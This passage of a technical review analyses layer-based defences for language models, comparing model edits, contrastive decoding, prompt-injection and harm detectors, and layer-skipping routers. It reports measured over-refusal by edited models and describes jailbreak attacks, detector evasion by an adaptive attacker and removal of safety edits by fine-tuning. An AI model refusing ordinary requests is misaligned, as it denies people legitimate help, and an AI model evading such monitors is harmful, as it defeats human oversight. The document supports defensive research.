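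Such broad protection from one example suggests that the edit makes the model more likely to refuse in general, which also harms its answers to ordinary questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model typically apologised and said it had no opinions or biases. Edited models also tended to repeat the same sentence. The KL term did little to prevent this damage. Without it, Mistral's score on general-knowledge questions fell by only another 1.5 points, and Llama-2's rose slightly. One ordinary request is probably not enough to represent everything a model should still do.

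Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases toxicity from the weights, whereas DPO leaves toxic weights in place and bypasses them. They report that DPO changed the signals entering the matrix that DINM edits, while DINM did not. But DINM could not have changed those signals, because it alters nothing before this matrix. They also found, using a probe, that DINM made the matrix 2.72% less toxic. That change is small compared with the change in behaviour, and the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

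### LED: early edits with late targets

LED uses the toxic layers only as targets, because Zhao and colleagues considered it impractical to remove all harmful knowledge from them. For each target layer t, the loss is

loss(t) = −log P(safe answer | harmful prompt, h(t))

where the probability comes from applying the model's output layer to the state after layer t. The targets are layers 29, 30 and 31 in both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Layer 31 is the last, so one of the three losses is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the other two ask the model to settle on the refusal slightly earlier.

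In Mistral, Zhao and colleagues use gradients to update layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15. They had found layers 2 to 6 by removing layers, and they added layers 13 to 15 to involve more of the network in the defence. In Llama-2, they update layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15. The training data are 200 harmful requests paired with safe answers and contain no jailbreak prompts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the edited models against five attacks, including GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a request; PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request; and DeepInception, which hides the request in an elaborate fictional scene. The average attack success rate on Mistral fell from 97% to 11.3%. Most attacks already failed on Llama-2 before the edit, and afterwards none succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10,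 fell from 7.26 to 7.08.

On Mistral, LED had a modest lead over the best competing method, SafeDecoding, which adjusts token probabilities during generation. SafeDecoding brought the average down to 15.8% without selecting toxic layers, but it lowered the MT-Bench score more than LED did, to 6.89.

### Layer-AdvPatcher: unlearning in late layers

Ouyang and colleagues edit the late layers themselves. They first train the layer with the highest toxic score to comply with harmful requests, then use the altered model to generate a varied set of harmful answers. These become examples for the original model to unlearn. The total loss has three parts:

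loss = log P(harmful answer | harmful prompt) + λ × [ −log P(random harmless text | harmful prompt) ] + β × KL

Minimising the first part of the loss makes the harmful answers less likely. This part has no lower limit, because each tenfold drop in an answer's probability reduces the loss by another 2.3. Used alone, it would keep changing the weights long after the model had stopped giving such answers. The second part trains the model to write something else instead, and the third keeps its predictions on normal text close to the original model's.

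In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the edit changes only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks in layers 29 and 30 and the normalisation before them. Most of the evidence about late layers, however, concerns MLP blocks.

The table gives two measures for each test. Judged harmfulness runs from 1 (harmless) to 5. HEx-PHI, like AdvBench, is a set of plain harmful requests, and the other three tests are jailbreak attacks.

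| Model and test | Judged harmfulness, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AdvBench | 3.14 | 2.43 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral, HEx-PHI | 3.00 | 2.59 | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral, GCG | 3.88 | 3.22 | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| Mistral, PAIR | 4.42 | 3.65 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Mistral, DeepInception | 4.22 | 4.26 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Llama-2, AdvBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
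| Llama-2, HEx-PHI | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama-2, GCG | 2.00 | 1.82 | 14.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama-2, PAIR | 1.95 | 1.75 | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama-2, DeepInception | 3.10 | 3.26 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

On Mistral, the two measures disagree in every row. Judged harmfulness fell in four of the five tests, while attack success rose in the same four. The training may explain this, because the second part of the loss teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text that contains no refusal phrase. If attack success is measured by matching refusal phrases, these answers count as successful attacks, even though a judge that reads them will rate them harmless. In that case, the edit made Mistral's answers less harmful without making the model refuse more often.

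On Llama-2, the improvement was one prompt out of 104 under GCG and two out of 44 under PAIR. DeepInception attacks succeeded more often and produced more harmful answers.

Elsewhere, the paper swaps the table's GCG and PAIR figures for the edited Mistral. The table is probably right, since 61 of the 104 GCG prompts is 58.65%.

As intended, the edit lowered the lens probability of affirmative tokens, sharply around the edited layers and also after the last layer. The Mistral results therefore suggest that making "Sure" less likely is not enough to stop a jailbreak. General ability was almost unchanged, with Mistral's score on the MMLU exam going from 49.3% to 49.7%, but an edit with little effect on harmful answers could also be expected to have little effect on anything else.

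In Llama-2, the edited layers (30 and 31) also come well after the peak in the toxic score. When Ouyang and colleagues compared edits to different parts of a layer, unlearning all of the layer's parameters gave the highest attack success. If these layers were the source of harmful answers, the most thorough edit should have lowered attack success the most. It may have done worse because late layers also produce refusals, as Weng and colleagues found, and the larger edit damaged that ability too.

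### Would the edit have worked elsewhere?

A successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layers were the source of the problem, since Wang and Veitch found that well-trained edits could work just as well at random attention heads. To test the choice of layers, researchers would need to repeat the same edit at random layers, at all layers, and at the layers a rival method picks, tuning the edit's strength separately each time. None of the three papers does all of this.

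| Method | Same edit at other layers | Edit to the whole model | Layers from a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | Layers 1, 15 and 31 in Mistral; a random layer in Llama-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, with more data | A different edit, at a layer located for facts |
| LED | Layers 4, 13 and 26 and two other groups in Mistral | LoRA, trained on the final output only | None |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | Other late layers only | An existing unlearning method | None |

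The DINM controls also include a version that adds the reminder without changing any weights. The table shows the average share of safe responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, this time including the prompt used for the edit. Layer numbers start at 1.

| Change to the model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Reminder only | 72% |
| Reminder and edit to layer 1 | 68% |
| Reminder and edit to layer 15 | 77% |
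| Reminder and edit to layer 31 | 78% |
| Reminder and edit to layer 32 (DINM's choice) | 97% |

The reminder alone provides about half of the total gain. The rest depends on the layer, and editing layer 32 works much better than editing any of the others. This advantage seems limited to the last layer, since editing layer 31, right next to the toxic layer, did hardly better than editing layer 15. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that edits work better the closer they are to the toxic layer.

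The last layer's success could have little to do with toxicity. The last MLP block feeds almost directly into the logits, so no later layer can weaken or cancel a change to it. Ten small steps there can make "I'm sorry" likely after almost any prompt. Ten steps at layer 15 may be too few, and giving each layer its own learning rate would test this. Repeating the edits with a harmless goal, such as starting every answer with "Well", would also help. If editing the last layer again worked best, its success against harmful prompts would not be evidence that it held the toxicity.

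The choice of layer matters less in Llama-2, where DINM usually picks layer 29. The share of safe responses was 65% with the reminder alone, 80% with an edit to a random layer, and 89% with DINM. Editing a random layer thus achieved about two thirds of DINM's improvement over the reminder alone.

DINM also did better than FT-L, which fine-tunes the MLP block of a single layer that patching experiments had linked to facts. On new prompts, DINM produced safe responses 87% of the time in Llama-2 and 97% in Mistral, compared with 74% and 57% for FT-L. This is the only comparison with a layer chosen by another method, and it can't isolate the effect of the layer choice because DINM also uses its own loss and reminder.

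LED's control experiments change which layers are edited but keep layers 29 to 31 as the targets. The next table shows the attack success rate on Mistral, averaged over four attacks. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Edited layers | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 (LED's choice) | 11% | 7.08 |
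| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Depth matters a lot, and editing a late layer barely works. But editing layer 13 worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and lowered the MT-Bench score less, even though layer 13 is not one of the safety layers that Zhao and colleagues found by removing layers. For this method, being early enough seems to matter more than being a safety layer. The last row of the table is odd because editing five safety layers and three late ones protected the model less than editing layer 4 alone. Training settings or chance could explain such differences, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence.

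LED and LoRA differ in more than which layers they edit. LoRA adjusted every layer using the same data as LED and left an average attack success rate of 48%, about four times LED's. When Zhao and colleagues restricted LoRA to the safety layers, it gave little protection except against one attack, so targeting those layers was not enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues think LED works because it trains several late layers to decode to a refusal. But LED also updates the weights directly, whereas LoRA adds low-rank changes, and this difference could be the reason instead. Training the same early layers on the final output alone, without LoRA, would separate the two explanations. More training data also brought LoRA closer to LED.

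The closest comparison Layer-AdvPatcher has to a whole-model control is the unlearning method it builds on. Ouyang and colleagues say Layer-AdvPatcher does better in most settings on Llama-2, but in their results its attack success rate is lower in two of the five tests, higher in two, and the same in one. One of the two improvements is doubtful because the older method's results for PAIR are identical to its results for DeepInception, and the 62% attack success rate reported for PAIR does not match any whole number of successes out of 44 prompts.

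### Newer models and stricter tests

Later researchers have repeated DINM on newer models and measured its side effects more closely. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a test that scores, from 0 to 100, how closely an edited model's answers to harmless instructions match the original model's. They also measured fluency on harmless requests, where a higher score means less repetition.

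| Model after DINM | Safe responses to new harmful prompts | Match on harmless instructions | Fluency, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 3.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87% | 13.6 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74% | 66.2 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The edited Llama-3 is almost perfectly safe, but it is nearly useless as an assistant. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell by less than two points, so most of the damage would not have shown up in the original tests. The three models also show a trade-off between safety and usefulness, since the safest one is the most damaged.

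After editing with FT-L, 91% of Llama-3's responses were safe, and its match on harmless instructions was 64.7. Editing a layer chosen for facts thus gave most of the protection with much less damage to the model, although neither edited model would be acceptable in practice.

Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original weights and adds an edited copy of one MLP output matrix. A classifier reads the state at the end of the prompt and sends only harmful requests through the edited copy. On Llama-3, this gave 99% safe responses and a match of 95.4. Without the classifier, when every request went through the edited matrix, the match fell to 6.7. This suggests that the edited matrix comes close to making the model refuse everything, and that the classifier makes the method selective.

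Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested DINM and a fine-tuning method on six models, including Qwen3-8B. Many of the answers classified as safe after DINM were severely repetitive, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which they call pseudo-detoxification. Stronger edits removed more unsafe answers but also produced more repetition. The main comparison used the learning rate that Wang and colleagues had chosen for Llama-2, which is fifty times their rate for Mistral, so some models may have been edited too strongly. But a method whose safe learning rate varies that much between models needs careful tuning for each one.

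Dong and colleagues also found that the edits became less effective when they covered several harmful behaviours at once. Whether an edit worked in other languages depended on the model and the method. These are serious limits for a defence based on single examples, since a deployed model faces many kinds of harm in many languages.

In later tests, LED also appears to reduce general ability more than first reported. Wang, Qiu and colleagues ran it on five models and confirmed that it blocks more attacks than LoRA on Vicuna-7B, where attacks succeeded on average 8.8% of the time with LED and 23.2% with LoRA. But LED lowered MT-Bench scores more than LoRA did on all five models. LED's loss was 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, about 1 point on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 points on Vicuna, compared with the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues had reported for Mistral. Part of LED's advantage over LoRA may therefore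 come from changing the model more. A fairer test would train a model with each method until both models had lost the same amount of general ability, then compare attack success rates.

The EVA method calculates its edit directly instead of training the weights. For each harmful request, a language model picks out the harmful word, such as "hack". EVA records how strongly each neuron in an MLP block fires at that word, averaged over several sentences, and searches for an MLP output that would make the model refuse. It then changes the output weights W so that this firing pattern leads to that output:

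new W = W + R Kᵀ ( C + K Kᵀ )⁻¹

The columns of K are the firing patterns, and R is the difference between the desired and current outputs. C summarises how the neurons fire on Wikipedia text and protects patterns that ordinary text uses. Suppose K holds a single pattern with a squared length of 4. If C has a value of 1 in the pattern's direction, the edit makes 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, of the desired change. If ordinary text uses that direction heavily and the value is 16, the edit makes only 4/(16 + 4), or 20%, of the change.

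EVA lowered average attack success from 31% to 0.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, and it lowered each model's MT-Bench score by about 0.35 points. These attacks had targeted the unedited models. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues generated new attacks against the edited models, the success rate rose to 11.3% on Qwen2.5 but only to 0.5% on Llama-3.1.

EVA takes its layers from earlier work on editing facts instead of searching for toxic layers, so it provides evidence about a rival way of choosing them. Wang, Qiu and colleagues also repeated the edit at different depths in two vision-language models. The best balance between safety and general ability was at layer 8 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where they tested layers up to 28, and at layer 9 in InternVL3.5-8B, where they tested up to 36. Like LED's controls, these results favour early layers. An early edit changes how the model represents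 a harmful word before later positions use that representation, so it can affect the whole answer without affecting other requests. DINM's edit to the last layer acts directly on the next token, which may be why the edited model refuses so indiscriminately.

A control in the same study shows that an edit can lower the attack success rate and still badly damage the model's general performance. For vision-language models, EVA also edits the response to one small region of the image, which it chooses by attention. Choosing the region at random reduced attack success to zero as well, but the model's score on a general test fell from 56.9 to 10.4. When EVA chose the region, the score was 55.5.

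### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune an open model for a new task after someone else has made it safer. The main results for DINM, LED and Layer-AdvPatcher come from models tested without this further training. The best evidence on whether such edits last through fine-tuning therefore comes from factual edits, which also change a small number of layers.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 factual edits to each of several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits. In one case, Llama-2-7B gave the edited answer 93% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after LoRA and 24% after full fine-tuning. Other edits remained almost intact, so how well an edit survives depends heavily on the model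 and the methods.

An obvious precaution is to freeze the edited layers during later training. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 with 1,000 edits from a method called AlphaEdit:

| Layers fine-tuned after the edit | Edits that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All | 91% |
| Only the edited layers | 58% |
| Only the other layers | 60% |

Freezing the edited layers gave worse results than training all the layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can change, each one changes more. An edit also depends on a particular pattern reaching the edited layer, and training earlier layers can alter that pattern without changing the edited weights. Lee and colleagues found that DPO works similarly, by shifting the input to toxic neurons that stay in the model.

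*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports, in contrast, that freezing the edited layer and training layers further away helped to preserve the edit. Edits were fragile in both studies, and this one attributes that to their concentration in a single layer. Knowledge from pretraining comes from many different texts and is probably spread over many layers, which makes it harder to overwrite. If that is right, local edits are easier to lose because they are small, which is also why they are attractive.

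Safety edits could behave differently from factual ones, because many different prompts trigger refusals, while a factual edit changes the answer to one question. But DINM's changes are at least as concentrated as most factual edits, and anyone with access to an open model's weights can fine-tune it, including people who want to remove its safeguards.

Stronger edits might last longer. Cheng and colleagues found that the factual edits that survived had changed the model's internal states more than the ones that disappeared. But Dong and colleagues found that stronger DINM edits made the model repeat itself more often.

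## Using layer readings while the model runs

DINM, LED and Layer-AdvPatcher all change a model's weights, and the strongest edits also damaged the model's ordinary answers. A developer can instead read the layers during generation without changing the weights, for instance to adjust the next token's probabilities or to flag a dangerous prompt before the model answers it. Unlike Ganguli and Moraffah's steering defence, these two uses don't change the model's internal states either. A third use, running only some of the layers, does change those states and gives the most direct evidence on whether late layers are harmful.

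### Contrasting layers at every token

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each next-token prediction by comparing it with readings from earlier layers. It builds on DoLa, a method that contrasts layers to reduce factual errors. All the readings come from the plain logit lens. The reading after the last layer, written q(E), is the model's normal output.

DINM's rule, which compares the states for a safe and an unsafe response, picks the toxic layer T. T stays the same for the whole response. DSCD chooses two other layers afresh at every token:

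S = the layer whose reading differs most from q(T)

H = the layer whose reading differs most from q(E)

Dong, Zhang and colleagues call S the safety layer and H the hallucination layer. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. They then combine the three readings and divide the normal output by the result:

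q(B) = q(H) − q(S) + q(T)

new P(w) = [ q(E, w) / q(B, w) ] / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies only to tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's normal probability, and all others get zero. Without this cutoff, a nonsense token could get the highest probability just because q(B) was tiny.

Suppose a model has three layers and three tokens, and DINM's rule has picked layer 2.

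| Reading | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (layer 0) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Layer 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2, the toxic layer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Layer 3, the normal output | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Combined reading q(B) | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Normal output divided by q(B) | 9.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Layer 1 differs most from the toxic layer (a divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the embedding), so it becomes the safety layer. The embedding differs most from the output (0.079, compared with 0.063 for layer 1), so it becomes the hallucination layer. "Sure" would normally be the most likely token, but DSCD gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.91.

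The method can fail because it takes the logarithm of q(B), which the subtraction can make negative. If layer 1 had given "Sorry" 0.66 instead of 0.60, q(B) for that token would have been −0.01, which has no real logarithm. The paper gives no rule for this case.

### What DSCD inherits from DINM

As in DINM, layer T may detect or oppose harm. DINM's rule also needs a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt before the model answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a faster version with a fixed toxic layer for each model: layer 28 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 31 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

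The choice of layer for Mistral is awkward because DINM had always picked the last layer in that model. The reading after that layer is the model's output, so contrasting it with the output would do nothing. DSCD numbers its readings from 0 for the embedding to 32 for the output, so its layer 31 is one step before the output. The two papers probably count layers differently, and DSCD may work on Mistral only because of that mismatch.

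The name "safety layer" is also too strong, since DSCD picks S only for being unlike T. In Llama-2 and Mistral, S is usually an early layer and H is mostly the embedding, where lens readings are least reliable. If T is close to the end, q(T) and q(E) will often be similar, so both searches will tend to find similar early readings. Then q(H) and q(S) roughly cancel, and DSCD just divides the output by the reading at T. In the example, this division alone would put "Sorry" at 0.53.

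Dividing one softmax distribution by another leaves only the difference between their logits, so in this simplified case DSCD ranks the plausible tokens by how much the layers after T raised their logits. DSCD is meant to weaken a late toxic layer, but here it strengthens the effect of the layers that follow it. That would help if those layers favour refusal, as Weng and colleagues found that late MLP blocks do.

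### Detoxification and fluency

The main test used SafeEdit, the set of adversarial prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to test DINM. A RoBERTa classifier judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the results for the version that locates T for each prompt. A higher fluency score means less repetition.

| Model | Safe responses, unmodified | With DSCD | Fluency, unmodified | With DSCD |
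|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.5% | 65.9% | 7.33 | 6.87 |
| Llama-2-7B, uncensored chat version | 36.0% | 50.9% | 6.85 | 6.37 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.1% | 57.9% | 7.82 | 7.49 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 43.3% | 51.3% | 7.22 | 6.03 |

The average gain was 11.8 points, but much of it depends on the classifier. Dong, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RoBERTa can only spot certain words. With GPT-4o judging, the gain shrank from 8.4 to 2.9 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 15.9 to 4.9 on Qwen2.

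Fluency fell in all four models, although the paper presents it as a strength of the method. In a separate comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the faster version lowered the success rate of PAIR attacks from 18% to 10% without changing fluency. SafeDecoding lowered the rate to 4%, with slightly lower fluency.

DINM protects far more strongly, with 95% safe responses on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but its fluency score was 5.85. Adding DSCD to DINM raised safe responses to 99% and lowered fluency to 5.11.

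DSCD's choice of layers to contrast may matter less than the theory suggests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, dividing by the toxic layer's reading alone added 4.2 points, and dividing by the hallucination layer's reading alone added 2.5. The hallucination layer's reading comes mostly from the embedding, yet it produced more than half the toxic layer's gain. The paper doesn't include a random layer as a control, which would have been useful.

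### Spotting prompt injections

Lens readings can also flag suspicious prompts without changing the output. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the text a model is processing, so that the model follows them instead of its user's request. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated a detection test that Belrose and colleagues had introduced. They gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the lens probability of every answer option at every depth. A standard outlier detector, trained only on curves of these probabilities from clean prompts, then flagged prompts whose curves looked unusual.

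They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked prompt gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Belrose and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection on five of the ten tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The other five include science exams and logic puzzles, and their averages can be calculated from the published means.

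| Model | Five easy tasks, trained lens | Five easy tasks, logit lens | Other five tasks, trained lens | Other five tasks, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

On the easy tasks, the logit lens, which needs no training, did as well as the trained lens. On the harder tasks, the trained lens did better only at 70 billion parameters, where it scored 0.80 against 0.68 on an easy science exam and 0.67 against 0.56 on another science test.

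The harder tasks may be harder because each question has its own answer options. In a yes-or-no task, the possible answers are the same few tokens on every prompt, so clean curves look alike and an attack stands out. For science questions, clean curves vary with the question and with how well the model can answer it.

Even the 0.997 result comes from a narrow test. The attack used one fixed wording, which was blatant enough to change the 8B model's answer on at least 93% of the examples in the typical task. The detector received the model's final probabilities as well as the earlier readings. Running the same detector on the final probabilities alone would be a fair way to measure what the middle layers add.

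### Signs of harm that persist under jailbreaks

Probes read the internal state directly, so they can detect harm even when it doesn't show up in the probability of any particular word. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last prompt token's state at each layer of seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model had written anything.

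Mid-layer probes could often still detect harm when a jailbreak worked. Reworded and disguised prompts reduced refusals by 41%, while probe accuracy fell by only 6%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a gap between recognising harm and acting on it, much as Zhou and colleagues had concluded in 2024, but they acknowledge that probes don't establish cause.

They also attribute the failure to late layers that override earlier safety signals. Their evidence is that, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the states for a refused prompt and its disguised version diverge sharply after layer 25. But the last layers prepare the next token, so their states should diverge whenever two prompts get different answers, even if earlier layers determined those answers.

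The 99% figure also comes from prompts that are easy to classify. The harmful training prompts were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by another AI model. In Qwen3-4B, the probes did poorly on the embedding and very well after a single layer, which suggests that simple cues in the wording were enough to tell the two sets apart.

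No single layer detected every kind of disguise. Some framings placed before a request could be detected in the early layers but not the late ones, while framings placed after it mostly disrupted the middle layers. Liu and colleagues therefore built a detector, Sentinel, that reads five to eight layers at once, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It averaged over 90% accuracy on four test sets and takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

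Three of those sets consist of prompts for image generators, as does the harmful training data. On the fourth, which mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. An ordinary text classifier that doesn't use the model's internals reached 0.84 on that set.

Using several layers made the detector harder to fool. Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who can see the detector's internals and optimises a prompt against it. A single-layer version failed every time, after 13 optimisation steps on average. The multi-layer version failed in up to 58% of cases. The researchers call such attacks "effectively" infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate that high.

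### Few false alarms and unfamiliar prompts

A monitor that reads every prompt must keep false alarms rare. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured what extra layers add under that condition. They used nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven sets of safe and unsafe prompts. By AUROC, reading all the layers hardly seemed worthwhile, at 0.955 compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. The benefit was clearer at a fixed rate of false alarms:

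| Detector | Unsafe prompts caught at 3% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| All layers, scores combined directly | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| All layers, Geometry-Lite | 64.3% | 75.0% |

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 prompts are unsafe. At a 3% false alarm rate, the single-layer detector catches 564 of them and Geometry-Lite catches 643. Each also flags 2,970 harmless prompts, so most of its alarms are false.

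Geometry-Lite first turns each layer's state into a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. It draws the boundary in three ways. The simplest uses the average state of safe training prompts, μ(safe), and of unsafe ones, μ(unsafe):

margin(ℓ) = ‖h(ℓ) − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖h(ℓ) − μ(safe)‖

A state that lies 5 units from the unsafe average and 3 from the safe one has a margin of 2. Of the other two boundaries, one uses the nearest training examples and the other uses a trained linear classifier. Geometry-Lite then summarizes each sequence of margins with 13 numbers, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side, and a small classifier combines them.

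Sim and Park tested which of these numbers matter. The numbers for how far and for how many layers a prompt stayed on the unsafe side gave an AUROC of 0.954, almost as high as the full set. Movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next gave only 0.900 and added almost nothing to the rest. Detection therefore relies mostly on the level of the signal rather than on the layer-to-layer changes that would show which layer produced it.

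On unfamiliar data the ranking changed. Sim and Park left out one prompt set at a time during training and tested on it. Averaged over all seven sets, AUROC fell to 0.842 for the best single layer and 0.898 for Geometry-Lite. On the three hardest sets, which include real users' messages, the simple averages did best:

| Boundary used, all layers | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, three hardest unfamiliar sets | Unsafe prompts caught there at 5% false alarms |
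|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three boundaries | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The trained classifier separated the two classes far more sharply in training, but it kept only 31% of that separation on these unfamiliar datasets, while the class averages kept 95% of theirs. The classifier had presumably learned details of particular datasets along with signs of harm. Even the best detector missed more than three in five unsafe prompts here, too many for it to serve as the only safeguard.

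### Why a detector need not find the cause

In the earlier toy model, the mark that layer 1 gives a harmful request stays in the residual stream, so a detector can read it after any of the three layers. The detector would work equally well if layer 3 ignored the mark and the model complied, because it needs only a difference that reliably accompanies harmful prompts. An edit, however, has to change something the output depends on. This may be why Pettyjohn and colleagues got strong toxic readings from MLP inputs in Llama-3-8B but found them a bad place to intervene.

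The same freedom to use features that merely accompany harm makes detectors less dependable. Such a feature, for example the style of a dataset, can disappear on new prompts, as it probably did for Sim and Park's linear classifiers. An attacker may also be able to change it without making the answer any less harmful. A monitor would be harder to evade if it read a feature the model needs to produce the harmful answer, but showing that the model needs it requires the causal tests that detection otherwise avoids.

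### Skipping layers to save computation

Some systems save computation by using a small network called a router to decide which layers to run for each token. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, October 2026) reported that two such systems built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were less safe than the full model. On jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the full model gave harmful answers 8% of the time, compared with 31% for DiffSkip and 42% for FlexiDepth. If late layers were simply harmful, skipping some of them should have made the model safer.

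FlexiDepth skips only layers in the second half of the network, from 17 to 32. Li and Harris restored the skipped layers at different stages:

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While the model reads the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While it writes the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

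Most of the safety benefit came from running the late layers on the prompt. But running them only on the prompt made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous.

They then restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. On this test's prompts, the rate of harmful answers started at 50%. It fell to 22% with layer 18 or 20 restored, but only to 47% with layer 23, and it didn't change with layer 32. Restoring some other layers made the model less safe, so safety depends on which layers run and doesn't rise steadily with their number. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so differences of one or two answers mean little.

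The skipped layers did not seem necessary for recognising harm. A probe at layer 16, before any skipping, already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 still classified 62 as harmful, but the model gave harmful answers to them. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases but left another 170 refusals in place, so refusal rarely depends on a single late layer. In one case, running a missing layer restored the refusal.

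### SafeDepth's router

SafeDepth trains a router to choose layers with safety in mind and leaves the original weights frozen. The router sees a token's current state, the layer number, and whether the model is reading the prompt or writing the answer. When it skips a layer, a small adapter estimates what the layer would have produced:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + U σ( D norm( h(ℓ−1) ) )

D compresses the state to a few dimensions, σ is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result. The model still computes the skipped layer's keys and values, the vectors that allow later tokens to attend to this one. Without them, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 67% to below 1%.

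The first stage of training rewards the router and adapters for predicting text well while running few layers. In the second stage, whenever the model gives a harmful answer, the training program changes the routing at one layer for the whole prompt and generates the answer again. If the new answer is safe, the program narrows the change down to individual tokens. It tries both running skipped layers and skipping layers that had run, and trains the router to make the changes that worked. It also uses harmless requests to guard against needless refusals.

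| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.8% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | 21.9% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
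| Correct answers, GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth, and much of the difference comes from its second training stage. Without that stage, the rate on WildJailbreak was 47%. The full model is two to five times safer than FlexiDepth on the jailbreak tests. Part of its lead on WildJailbreak may come from a tendency to refuse prompts in that style whether or not they are harmful, since it also refused 22% of the harmless ones.

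Any saving in computation depends on the task. SafeDepth needed 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because refusals are shorter than harmful answers.

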